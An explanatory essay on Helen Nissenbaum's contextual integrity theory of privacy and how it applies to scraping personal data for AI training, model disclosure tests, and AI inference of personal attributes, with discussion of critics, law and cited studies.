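# Helen Nissenbaum on contextual integrity, AI training data and generative AI

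## What contextual integrity says about privacy

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, holds that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information and that the norms of the social setting determine which flows are appropriate. Nissenbaum is a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, where she directs the Digital Life Initiative, a programme on digital technology and society. She first used the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with watching people in public places, and gave the full account in her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*.

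Most of this work predates generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), and Nissenbaum has said little about it. In *'People conflate privacy with secrecy'*, an interview for the University of Texas, Wolman (2024) asked her how AI fits into the theory. She answered that by AI she mainly means decision systems built on personal data, such as software that predicts whether a mortgage applicant will repay. She called generative AI "the hand-wavy part". She thought her theory could help there in ways that rival theories could not, but described the effort as "very much a work in progress".

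In July 2025 Justin Hendrix interviewed Nissenbaum about surveillance, authoritarianism and AI for the Tech Policy Press podcast episode *Protecting Privacy and Dissent in an Age of Authoritarianism and AI* (2025). The slides for her lecture that November, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2025), include ChatGPT and the facial recognition company Clearview as examples but are mostly about the theory itself. The rest of what she has said about AI is in a handful of short essays and talks, some of them with co-authors. Readers therefore have to infer much of her view of AI training data from the theory.

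### Contexts and their norms

Nissenbaum starts from the idea that social life divides into distinct domains, which she calls contexts, such as healthcare, education, politics, family and commerce. Each context has its own roles, activities and kinds of information. In healthcare, these include physicians and patients, examinations and blood tests, and symptoms and diagnoses. Each context also has purposes and values. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, admits that her earlier work gave these too little emphasis and says they define the essence of a context. They are also the part people dispute. Most people agree that healthcare should cure disease and relieve pain, but they disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure, or whether a doctor may steer a patient's choices.

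A context is not a place or a medium, so a physician who hears about an illness over the phone owes the patient the same confidentiality as in the consulting room.

Within each context, privacy norms govern who may pass what information to whom. Some are laws or professional codes, and others are unspoken, such as the expectation that a friend will not repeat the details of one's troubled marriage. Many norms require disclosure. Landlords expect prospective tenants to show that they can pay the rent, and voters expect to know how their representatives voted.

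### Five parameters

A full statement of a privacy norm specifies five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). These conditions include consent, confidentiality, payment, reciprocity, legal compulsion and a judge's warrant. Nissenbaum finds all five parameters in a rule she cites from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, under which a healthcare organisation may disclose a patient's psychotherapy notes to that patient only if the psychiatrist has approved it. The patient is both subject and recipient here, but the transmission principle is the psychiatrist's approval.

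If a description leaves out a parameter, it fits several different flows, and people can reach opposite verdicts without noticing that they have different flows in mind. "Universities give parents information about students' progress" might describe a report that the student has authorised or one sent without the student's knowledge. "An app shared her location" omits the recipient, and as Nissenbaum told Wolman, people care whether their location goes to the FBI, their family or an advertiser. In two large surveys that she ran with the business ethicist Kirsten Martin, respondents' judgments were sensitive to all five parameters, and descriptions that left some out proved ambiguous.

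An incomplete description can also hide a change. A street camera changes the transmission principle even though the scene in view is the same, because people in a street can normally see who is looking at them, and a camera removes that reciprocity. Defenders of street cameras leave this out when they argue that passers-by could already see everyone in the street.

When a patient tells a doctor in confidence about a chest pain, the patient is both the subject and the sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information type is a symptom, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. Ordinary healthcare norms permit this flow. The table changes one parameter at a time and keeps the other four fixed.

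| Parameter changed | The new flow | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient describes a colleague's chest pain | Doubtful, though a parent may describe a child's |
| Sender | The patient's employer tells the doctor about the pain | Inappropriate, outside an emergency |
| Recipient | A job interviewer asks for the same fact and hears it in confidence | Inappropriate |
| Information type | The patient has to tell the doctor how he voted | Inappropriate, since treatment does not depend on it |
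| Transmission principle | The doctor hears of the pain on terms that let her sell the fact | Inappropriate |

These variations apply Nissenbaum's scheme, but most of the cases are not hers. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), her own version is that patients accept a physician sharing their information with a specialist but would be shocked to learn that the physician had sold it to a marketing company. The last row of the table matters most for what follows. The people and the symptom are the same as before, so a law that only sorted data into "sensitive" and "ordinary" would treat it no differently.

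Contextual integrity may need a sixth parameter. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, has urged her to add one for how the recipient uses the information. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was increasingly persuaded, because one company can buy another and acquire its data even where rules would have limited or forbidden a transfer between them. Her 2025 lecture still lists five parameters. The question matters for AI training because a company may hold data properly and then use it for a new purpose.

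### The three-part test for new practices

The first check on a practice is mechanical. An evaluator describes the flow in all five parameters, looks for the norm that governs it and compares the two. A mismatch is a violation on its face, but Nissenbaum does not stop there, since a theory that condemned every departure from custom would also condemn improvements. She gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt and then compares the old practice with the new one on three counts:

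1. **Interests.** Who gains and who loses, including shifts in power as well as money?
2. **Wider social values.** What happens to fairness, autonomy, free speech, democracy and the like?
3. **The purposes and values of the context.** Does the flow help healthcare to heal, or education to teach?

Medical confidentiality shows why Nissenbaum needs the third count. On interests alone, a patient's wish to avoid embarrassment or discrimination competes with an employer's wish to hire healthy staff and a drug company's wish to find customers, and the argument can go on indefinitely. The purposes of healthcare give a different kind of reason to protect confidentiality. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, keep switching doctors or avoid care altogether, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. In the Texas interview, she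 gave the example of someone who skips a COVID test for fear of publicity and infects twenty others.

The same reasoning can count against the patient. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes have to report a case to public health officials whatever the patient prefers, because the reports help contain disease or trace a toxic chemical. So the purposes of the context affect the result of the test, and they can differ from the data subject's interests.

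A norm or flow that passes this test is legitimate in Nissenbaum's sense, meaning that it serves the purposes and values of its context. Privacy, as she defines it, requires flows to conform to *legitimate* norms, whether or not those are the customary ones. Her 2010 book presented the test as a comparison between a new practice and an older counterpart. By 2019 she had dropped this requirement because she had met so many practices without a plausible predecessor. An evaluator may now map the flow and go straight to the three questions. When she told Wolman that her theory had something to offer on generative AI, she pointed to the part about the ends and purposes of contexts.

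### Neither secrecy nor control

Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income has given up no privacy, because that flow is appropriate. Her definition also covers information that is not secret, so she rejects the defence that anyone may take whatever is publicly available. Many people instead equate privacy with secrecy and treat any disclosure as a loss of privacy. Nissenbaum thinks this damages the case for privacy. Security, medicine, research and commerce all need information to move, so privacy as secrecy has to be "balanced" against nearly everything people value, and it will often lose.

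At a June 2026 symposium, in a session that Nissenbaum chaired, Sophia Wushanley of the University of Michigan objected that privacy often works by stopping the flow of information (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026, *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*). Wushanley would say that a doctor who reports a patient's disease to the authorities may cause a justified loss of privacy, whereas Nissenbaum would say that an appropriate report causes no loss.

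The other familiar definition of privacy is a person's control over information about themselves. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) argues that control is only one aspect of the right to privacy. Control by the subject is one transmission principle among many. It suits some flows, such as when a mortgage applicant signs a waiver that lets a bank see a credit report, but suits others badly. Taxpayers cannot choose whether the tax office learns what they earn, yet they have a strong claim that the office keep the figure confidential. Nissenbaum objects to notice and consent, the practice of treating any use of data as acceptable once a user has agreed to a policy, for the same reason.

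Contextual integrity is harder to apply than the two definitions it rejects, privacy as secrecy and privacy as control. Those are comparatively easy to check, by finding out whether the information got out or whether the person agreed. Deciding whether a flow of information is appropriate takes judgment, and the most serious criticism of the theory concerns who would make that judgment.

### Would the theory help the companies it criticises?

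Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, believes that contextual integrity would erode privacy if courts adopted it as a legal standard. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), he imagines a neutral judge who applies the theory in good faith to disputes between individuals and companies that collect data. He predicts that the companies would win in the long run.

One reason is that the framework is vague. The judge must weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values, with no ranking among them and no guidance on whether the purposes of the context outweigh these general values. The context itself is open to dispute. Nissenbaum has likened web search to research in a library, and concluded that search histories should be strictly confidential. Google could answer that its users are customers, or even the product it sells to advertisers. It could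 also accept the comparison and argue that it may demand identification before every search, since Diamantis had to hand over his driving licence to get his son a library card. The side that can afford better lawyers has an advantage in such arguments.

His other main reason is that a company can change its practices so slowly that no single step is shocking enough to provoke a lawsuit, and each new practice becomes the norm against which judges measure the next. A judge's mistake is also harder to undo when it permits a flow than when it forbids one. The company can slightly alter a forbidden flow and try again, but people get used to a permitted one, and individuals have no comparable way to reopen the question.

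Nissenbaum's 2015 essay, written ten years earlier, contains the best available answer to the dispute over contexts. She was commenting on a White House proposal that companies should respect the "context" in which consumers provide data, and she foresaw that businesses would define the word to suit themselves. She distinguished context as a social domain from context as a technology platform, an industry sector or a business model, and argued that only the first could improve on business as usual. In her view, business needs count, but business interests cannot be the "sole arbiters of context". On this reading, a judge cannot learn what people are doing when they search from Google's account of how it makes money. Her approach also answers the library card comparison, though she does not discuss it. She tells evaluators to look for analogues with a similar function or purpose, and a library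 checks identity largely because it lends out books that it wants back, whereas a search engine lends nothing.

Slow change is a harder problem for Nissenbaum. She can reply that the three-part test applies to entrenched norms as well as new practices, so a bad norm does not become legitimate with age. She says roughly this to critics who think customs mostly reflect the wishes of the powerful, but she offers it as a "hope" that careful evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention". This answers the charge that the theory approves of whatever norms exist, but it doesn't address Diamantis's point about the lack of a plaintiff.

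Diamantis's criticism that contextual integrity is vague is partly right. He goes too far in suggesting that under the theory there may be no clear-cut violations at all. A doctor who sells information about a patient's symptoms breaks a settled norm and undermines the purpose of healthcare, and a judge would easily see that. The criticism has more force against practices that no settled norm covers, and AI has produced many of these. Diamantis grants that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available, and suggests repairing it by favouring one party's view of the context, ranking the values, or banning some practices outright, such as facial recognition in public spaces. But he doubts that the theory would still be recognisable afterwards.

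Nissenbaum's texts suggest settling most of these questions before they reach court instead. In her 2025 lecture, she recommends that regulators map information flows using all five parameters, consult experts from the relevant field and impose substantive limits where necessary. A judge would then apply a specific rule, like the one on psychotherapy notes, instead of having to weigh democracy against efficiency. But someone still has to write the rule, and Diamantis chose judges for his thought experiment partly because he considers them less vulnerable to industry capture than legislators and regulators.

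## Scraping personal data to train models that may repeat it

AI companies gather much of their training data by scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk, and many of these pages contain personal information. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Clearview AI, which identifies faces by matching them against photographs from the web, have defended their data practices by saying in their privacy policies that they collect only "publicly available" data. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), Nissenbaum and Severin Engelmann, a postdoctoral fellow at her Digital Life Initiative, reply that this describes a type of information but does not specify the other parameters of the flow.

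"Publicly available" is also an odd type of information, because it describes who can access a fact, not what the fact is about. A football score and a stranger's diagnosis can both be publicly available. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that data brokers have relied on the same omission for decades to justify compiling dossiers on individuals from public records. Lawmakers can respond by reclassifying an item from public to private, as happened with the Social Security number in the US. Engelmann and Nissenbaum consider this a stopgap at most, since AI keeps getting better at inferring private facts from public ones.

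In a footnote they add that OpenAI's case is slightly more complicated, because the company also obtains data through licensing agreements. A licence supplies some of the missing details, namely a sender, a recipient and conditions. But OpenAI signs it with whoever holds the data, and the people the data describe may have no part in the deal.

### A post on a support forum

This invented example applies Nissenbaum's theory to a case she has not discussed. A woman writes on an online forum for people with depression that she has stopped taking her medication and has not told her husband. She gives her first name, town and job. Anyone can read the forum without an account. An AI company scrapes it and trains a chatbot on the text, and a year later the chatbot repeats her story to a stranger who asks about her.

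| Parameter | The original post | Copying into a training set | Repetition to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A woman with depression who wants support | The same woman, as one of millions of authors | The same woman, as an identifiable individual |
| Sender | The woman herself | The forum's operator, perhaps unknowingly | The AI company, through its chatbot |
| Recipient | Other members, and anyone else who visits the forum | A company that develops AI models | Someone with no connection to the forum |
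| Information type | Symptoms, treatment and a marital secret | The same | The same |
| Transmission principle | Members share in return for support and expect others not to carry their stories elsewhere | The company copies the text without asking and may keep it indefinitely | The chatbot supplies the story on request, with no duty of confidence |

The information type is the same in all three columns, so a defence based on it applies equally to all three flows. The second and third flows depart from what members expect, and Nissenbaum's three-part test is then used to judge whether those departures are justified.

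It is unclear whether the copying is justified. The company gains a product and its users gain a better chatbot, while the woman bears the risk that her story will resurface. Freedom of inquiry favors letting people learn from public text, but autonomy weighs against using her account of an illness for a purpose she never considered. The forum exists to help people with depression. If members learn that companies copy what they write, some may hold back or leave, as patients hold back from doctors they do not trust. But a chatbot trained on such posts may also help people with depression by giving better answers to those too ashamed to post. Much depends on whether members withdraw and whether the company can stop the chatbot from repeating what it has learned.

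The repetition fails on all three counts. The stranger satisfies some curiosity, or may be her employer, while she may lose her job or her marriage. No public debate depends on whether she takes her medication. Few people would confess anything on a support forum if a chatbot might repeat it to anyone who asked.

The parameters can also be used to find remedies. If the company removed names, towns and jobs before training, the subject would become an anonymous patient, and the copying would be easier to defend. A licence from the forum's operator would help her less, since the operator would be selling members' stories, much as the physician in Nissenbaum's example sells a patient's information to a marketing company.

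The last sender in the table is the least clear entry. Nissenbaum describes senders by their social roles, such as doctor or friend, which carry obligations, but a chatbot has no settled role. At a symposium on contextual integrity in Brussels in May 2025, Alisa Frik of the International Computer Science Institute presented a planned survey of chatbot users. Participants discussed whether the survey could simply name the chatbot as the sender or had to define its role in society, but they did not resolve the question, according to *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025).

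### Public records and bystanders

The companies' defence also depends on the assumption that people stop caring where information goes once it is public. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin tested this assumption in a 2017 study of public records. They used a factorial vignette survey, in which respondents rate the appropriateness of short scenarios whose details the researchers systematically vary. The recipient might be a bank, an employer or a friend, and the source might be an individual, a government or a data broker. According to the abstract on The Living Library, the information was of kinds often found in government records: voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership.

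Respondents objected whenever a data broker was the immediate source, even though the same facts were available in public records. They also rejected some uses of facts that they considered easy to find. These ratings show what people expect, but in Nissenbaum's theory that does not make the expectation legitimate. The scenarios were also about recipients such as banks and employers, not AI training. Still, the study undermines the inference that anyone may take information because anyone can look it up, since people who accept that a record is open can still object to a company that collects and resells it.

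Nissenbaum took up a related problem on 15 September 2026, in a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Princeton did not stream or record the talk, and the abstract, *The Bystander Privacy Problem* (Princeton CITP, 2026), only outlines her argument. It begins with Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have angered the public but drawn no decisive response from regulators. Nissenbaum blames the lack of a decisive response partly on a privacy framework that has shaped regulators' thinking for decades despite "overwhelming counterevidence". The abstract does not identify the framework. She also argues that singling out bystanders for special treatment spreads "dominant truisms that we'd be better off without".

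The abstract does not mention training data, but her point about bystanders also applies to scraping. Suppose the woman's post also described the overdose of her sister, a bystander who never posted anything. A special rule for people like the sister would imply that the woman, by posting, had given up any claim of her own. An evaluator applying contextual integrity would ask, for both women, who receives the information, in what role and on what terms.

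### The exception for public data

Many privacy laws still depend on the public/private distinction. Engelmann and Nissenbaum write that the law usually gives extra protection to sensitive or private information and little or none to whatever counts as public. The California Consumer Privacy Act, for example, excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. This exception covers government records and anything that a business reasonably believes the person has made available to the general public. It probably covers the woman's post on an open forum, and if so, the Act gives her no say over the company's copy.

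Lawmakers had good reasons for the exception. Without it, journalists, historians and search engines might need permission to repeat what anyone can read in a newspaper or a court file. But on Nissenbaum's theory, the exception wrongly treats one fact about a flow, that anyone can read the information, as permission for every later flow. Courts open their records so that citizens can check how judges behave, which does not entitle a company to use those records for anything it likes.

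The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exception for public data, so a company needs a legal basis to scrape personal data even if they are public. The main exception is that the ban on processing sensitive data, such as health information, does not cover data that the person has "manifestly made public". For training, companies can try to rely on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override the company's.

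At the Brussels symposium, the legal researcher Bilgesu Sumer of KU Leuven described how the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats this argument. AI developers may rely on legitimate interest both to train and to deploy a model, but it is not a "default" justification. They have to balance the interests on each side, and sensitive data should not be involved. By this standard the forum post should stay out of the training set, though a scraper that copies millions of pages will not easily detect every such post.

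In a prominent case that same month, the authorities accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interest. Ireland's Data Protection Commission allowed the company to train on the public posts of its adult users in Europe, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Meta was using posts from its own platforms, and its users could object, but someone whose words a scraper has copied from an unrelated site may not know which company to object to.

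Sumer doubted that the GDPR can cope with collection on this scale. The balancing exercise depends partly on what people reasonably expect, and she argued that large technology companies have led people to expect privacy violations. This is close to Diamantis's worry that slow change turns bad practices into norms. Sumer also objected that, under the law, the risk that counts is actual harm to a specific individual. If that risk is small, legitimate interest may justify the processing even where a larger group stands to suffer significant harm. She thought contextual integrity could protect groups better, but asked whether it needs different or additional parameters to identify the context when companies collect data for generative AI.

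### The case for training on the open web

A depression forum is a hard case for AI companies, but most of what they scrape is very different. People write encyclopaedia articles, software manuals and film reviews for strangers to read. Search engines already copy the same pages, and few authors mind. A company can train a model on a post without any employee reading it, and the model mostly learns general patterns from it. Companies cannot in practice ask every author on the web for permission. If the law required licences, the richest companies could afford them, but universities and small firms depend on free collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

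These are good arguments, and contextual integrity can accommodate all of them, because its three-part test already covers who gains, who loses and what society gets out of the practice. New uses of old data can also fit the terms on which people supplied them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, which learned from structures that more than 50,000 biologists had donated to an open database since 1971. They use the example to make a point about data quality, but it also shows people contributing to a shared scientific resource that an AI system later used for science. However, protein structures are not personal information, and the members of a depression forum have made no comparable donation.

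The search engine comparison supports copying personal data more than it supports repeating it. A search engine normally sends the reader to the original page, where the forum's name, its rules and the surrounding conversation show what kind of place it is. A chatbot can give the reader the story without any of that context.

A deeper difficulty is that there may be no norm for scraping to break. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note in a footnote that norms do not govern every flow, so whether a flow is appropriate may be "indeterminate". They add in the next footnote that a flow without an established norm can still be legitimate or illegitimate, depending on whether it supports the purposes and values of its context. So an evaluator who finds no norm for scraping can still ask how it affects the context the data came from.

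Under the theory, whether scraping is acceptable therefore depends on where the data came from. Support forums have a fairly strong norm against repeating people's stories elsewhere, so a company that copies from them should have to justify it. Comments under a recipe come with few norms that copying could violate. To apply the theory, regulators would need to sort training data by the context it came from. That is far more work than sorting it into public and private, and a company with billions of pages will say that it cannot be done. But a company that can already filter its data for spam could start with easier cases, such as excluding known health forums.

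In *The Great Regulatory Dodge*, Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen (2023) write that legitimate governance institutions, formal and informal, often have to interpret which information flows are appropriate. Companies had scraped much of the web for AI training before any such institution considered whether this was appropriate.

### Testing what models disclose

The lack of settled norms is also a problem for researchers who test language models. These models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, cite attacks that reconstruct training data and others that infer whether a particular document was part of it. A separate line of research uses contextual integrity to test whether a model shares information appropriately, or can at least recognise when sharing would be wrong.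 Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examined nine works of this second kind and argue that all nine apply the theory inadequately. They reduce it to four tenets:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
2. Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms.
3. A description of a flow needs all five parameters.
4. The three-part test determines whether a norm is ethically legitimate.

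Seven of the nine works satisfy the third tenet, but only one satisfies the first. The others use the theory to pursue some other idea of privacy, such as preventing leaks of "sensitive" data or sharing as little as possible. None satisfies the second or fourth.

The failures on the second tenet come from substituting laws or surveyed preferences for norms. Some researchers use statutes such as HIPAA, but a law can permit what a norm forbids. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Others use surveys, which record preferences. A majority might dislike the rule that doctors report certain diseases, even though the rule serves public health. One widely used test, ConfAIde, also describes flows with only three of the five parameters. ConfAIde took its format from a survey by Martin and Nissenbaum, who had simplified it for their respondents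 and acknowledged that a full version would need all five.

The fourth tenet sets a very high standard, because no benchmark can establish that a norm is ethically legitimate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend deliberation among researchers, governments and industry. They accept that the earlier tests are still useful, as long as their designers do not claim to measure privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

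Their own audit has the same problem. In the 2024 version, they asked seven models to rate information flows on a five-point scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable. They call the pattern in a model's ratings its "privacy bias". One set of 6,912 scenarios concerned smart devices such as fitness trackers. Models often change their answer when the wording or the order of the options changes, so the researchers put each scenario to the six open models in 33 forms, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in nine, and kept only the scenarios with a consistent majority answer. GPT-4o mini consistently rated sharing data for advertising and storing it indefinitely as unacceptable. On 98 further scenarios from ConfAIde, most models' ratings differed from those of human respondents. But the human ratings come from a crowd survey, one of the substitutes for norms that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu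 reject in their 2025 paper.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2026) have since published the audit in a journal article, *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, which presents it as a tool that can help developers evaluate the ethical and social effects of their models. They report that the biases vary with a model's size and optimisation even when the training data are similar. This weakens the original aim of using a model's answers to find out what it had learned from its undisclosed training data, because the data cannot fully explain why two models trained on similar data answer differently.

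A model may also disclose information even when its internal activity marks the disclosure as inappropriate. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four small open models. The classifiers distinguished appropriate from inappropriate information flows with near-perfect accuracy. The researchers then had the models play characters who knew a secret. Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. Half of these called for sharing and half for discretion, so its failure rate when discretion was called for could be as high as 85%. It also leaked private information in 24.1% of 270 ConfAIde scenarios about confidences among several people.

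Wang and colleagues reduced the 42.5% to 5% by adjusting the model's internal activity along three directions, which correspond to information type, recipient and transmission principle. They left out subject and sender because, they said, these do not directly determine whether a flow is appropriate, and they found that the method worked worse with them included. Leaving them out may be sound engineering, but it contradicts Nissenbaum's theory and even their own opening example, in which Steve may tell his friend Nancy about his sexual orientation but Nancy may not tell Bob, partly because the sender has changed. They also used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify which answers were leaks, and the audit had found that such models have privacy biases of their own.

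These results provide little evidence about the case of the woman on the forum. The researchers put the secret in the role-play scenarios, whereas a chatbot could reveal hers only if it had memorised her post during training. The four models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers could test her case by adding invented posts to a model's training data and then questioning the model as a stranger, an employer and a fellow forum member. People who run or use support forums could then judge which answers were appropriate. Their judgments would come closer to the second tenet than a statute or a general survey does.

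## Models that infer personal information

A model can also infer facts that people never disclosed, unlike the secret that the woman in the forum example wrote down herself. Such inferences are a harder problem for both privacy law and contextual integrity. In 2019 Nissenbaum described them with the metaphor of a data food chain, in which analysts use lower-order data to produce higher-order data. The retailer Target, for example, analysed its customers' purchases to infer which of them were pregnant.

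### Up and down the data food chain

Nissenbaum asks evaluators to judge each flow of information separately, and she does not accept either of two general rules about such inferences. The first, which is the usual defence of them, is that a company may infer what it likes from data it holds properly. Under this rule, the lax norms for information about vitamin and toiletry purchases also apply to the pregnancy that Target infers from them. The second, which common sense suggests, is that the strict norms for information about pregnancy should also apply to the vitamin purchases. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook breaks them by inferring it from the user's friends.

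Her analogy is a fertiliser bomb. Nobody would defend one by saying its ingredients are harmless, and the bomb's danger can justify controls on the ingredients too. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring anyone buying more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register.

Data at the bottom of the chain are harder for her theory to handle. A mouse click reaches the computer as an electrical pulse, and it means something only once someone interprets it as an order for shoes or a search for syphilis. Nissenbaum calls such pulses, GPS coordinates and sensor readings "data primitives". Privacy norms concern things that people understand, such as diagnoses and addresses, so no norm covers a pulse. One manufacturer of smart building systems insisted that it could not design privacy into them because they recorded only temperature, light and motion, but those readings can show where people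 are and how many are in a room.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) makes this a general objection, arguing that contextual integrity covers only meaningful data and so cannot be used to judge the many AI services that constantly infer new information. This objection is too broad, because an inferred pregnancy is meaningful and has its own norms. The theory's gap is at an earlier stage, when an engineer has to decide whether to collect readings without knowing what they will reveal. Nissenbaum admits this gap and calls it "untenable" to wait for violations to surface. She would put the burden of proof on the companies, since many of them know very well what they can infer.

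She also doubts that rival theories avoid the problem. Someone who defines privacy as secrecy or control still has to explain why some data deserve protection and others do not, and that explanation will depend on what the data mean.

### The case against privacy nihilism

Some scholars have concluded that privacy law should stop relying on types of data altogether. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this position privacy nihilism. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

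1. AI can infer everything from everything, so ordinary data can reveal any sensitive fact.
2. Privacy laws in the US, the EU, Canada and China give extra protection to listed types of sensitive data, such as health or religion.
3. A company can therefore learn sensitive facts without ever collecting the data that these laws protect.
4. The lists are useless, and lawmakers should abandon them.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum criticize the claim that AI can infer everything from everything. They argue that many of the most famous demonstrations of this claim depend on "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complex concept, such as depression, onto convenient data that represent it poorly or not at all. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns chance patterns in its training data and fails on new data. A conceptually overfitted model can still do well on new data if the testers use the same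 poor labels.

It can enter at three stages, beginning with data collection. Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare developers to the drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Social media profiles are easy to collect, so researchers who want to infer political orientation, for example, gather everything in them, including likes and numbers of friends, and look for patterns that match the party some users have declared. They seldom start by explaining what political orientation is and which data are relevant to it.

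Developers next create the ground truth, the labels from which a model learns. For example, companies pay workers to sort photographs of people into fixed racial categories, and usually settle disagreements by majority vote. The model then learns the majority's answer as if it were a fact. Other developers take their labels from questionnaires.

At the evaluation stage, developers treat a high accuracy score as proof that the model works. But Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that nobody, themselves included, can say how high the score must be. The people who choose the tests also often benefit from good results.

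### Depression, emotion and politics

Engelmann and Nissenbaum's main example of poor ground truth is *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (Reece and Danforth, 2017), which used 43,950 photos from 166 Instagram users, 71 of whom had a history of depression. Its model used the colours of the photos and the number of faces, likes and comments. Photos from the depressed group tended to be bluer, greyer and darker. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that clinicians diagnose depression from interviews, medical history and examinations as well as questionnaires, and that colours capture very little of this.

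Engelmann and Nissenbaum are slightly wrong to write that the researchers used a questionnaire to classify people as depressed or healthy. Reece and Danforth grouped people by their reported history of depression and used the questionnaire for screening. Grouping by history makes the labels weaker, if anything, because someone with a history of depression is not depressed every day, as Reece and Danforth acknowledge. However, Engelmann and Nissenbaum also call the colours "conceptually unrelated" to depression, when Reece and Danforth chose them because earlier studies had linked depression to a preference for darker, greyer colours.

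The results are a better reason for doubt. In every 100 observations, each covering one user's posts on one day, the model correctly flagged 37 from the depressed group and missed 17. It wrongly flagged 23 from the healthy group and classified only 23 correctly. Reece and Danforth compare this favourably with the record of general practitioners, who were wrong in most of their diagnoses of depression in a large review. But 54% of the model's observations came from the depressed group, while only 22% of the doctors' patients were depressed. Among 1,000 patients like the doctors', a model with the same error rates would flag about 540 and be right about 28% of them, whereas the doctors would flag about 240 and be right about 38%.

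Some models base one inference on another, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call "proxy hopping". They describe a 2016 study by Olsen and Torresen that used a phone's accelerometer, its motion sensor, to infer how someone was moving, and then used the movement to infer the person's emotion. Errors can compound. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model identifies the movement correctly in 800 of 1,000 readings and gets the emotion right in 75% of those, or 600. If it picks one of four emotions at random in the other 200, it will get 50 more right by chance. Its overall accuracy is then 65%, which a developer would hide by reporting only the separate scores of 80% for movement and 75% for emotion.

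In discussing evaluation, Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a model "works" if it predicts from a face, with 72% accuracy, whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican. They cite *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024), whose main results are correlations. The researchers photographed 591 people with neutral expressions and no make-up, jewellery or facial hair. The algorithm's predictions correlated with the participants' political views at .22 after adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity, and at .31 when it could also use those facts. Human raters' predictions correlated at .21. The algorithm's correlation fell to about .13 on photographs of 3,401 politicians.

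If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of .22 would let the algorithm pick the more liberal of two random people about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The labels are sound because the participants answered five questions about their own voting and views, and their answers were highly consistent. So this study is a poor example of conceptual overfitting, but it is also weak evidence that AI can infer everything from everything.

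### What language models infer from text

Conceptual overfitting is a fault of models that developers train on convenient data and labels, but a general-purpose language model can infer personal facts without such training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes of each user. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy was 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

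The objections to the Instagram study do not apply to this inference, because the clue is relevant to the conclusion and anyone can check the reasoning. Ogbogu (2026) applies Nissenbaum's theory to the same example in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*. He argues that Reddit users expect to share their thoughts in a discussion, but not to disclose sensitive demographic facts to anyone who can analyse their posts.

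GPT-4's score of 85.5% measures how often it agreed with the conclusions of Staab and colleagues, who had no answers from the users themselves. They drew these conclusions by reading the profiles, sometimes with the help of search engines. They counted only the attributes of which they were at least "quite certain", which came to 1,066 of a possible 4,160. GPT-4 could infer a lot about some people, but its score does not mean that it could learn 85.5% of the facts about anyone.

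These inferences were also hard to prevent. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial software that removed places, names, organisations, ages and numbers, and GPT-4 still identified the location about 55% of the time. A company that deletes names, towns and jobs from the support forum's posts before training may therefore leave enough clues for someone to work out the deleted details.

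Those experiments are now three years old. *GraphProfiler* (2026) presents a system that scores 86.7% across eight attributes on a test called SynthPAI and 84.6% on another dataset, PANDORA. GPT-4's 85.5% came from a different test, so the similar scores are little evidence about progress. *SPARC* (2026) explains that language models playing invented people wrote SynthPAI's comments, which lets researchers share them without exposing anyone. A high score on SynthPAI therefore partly reflects how well one language model can find clues in text written by another.

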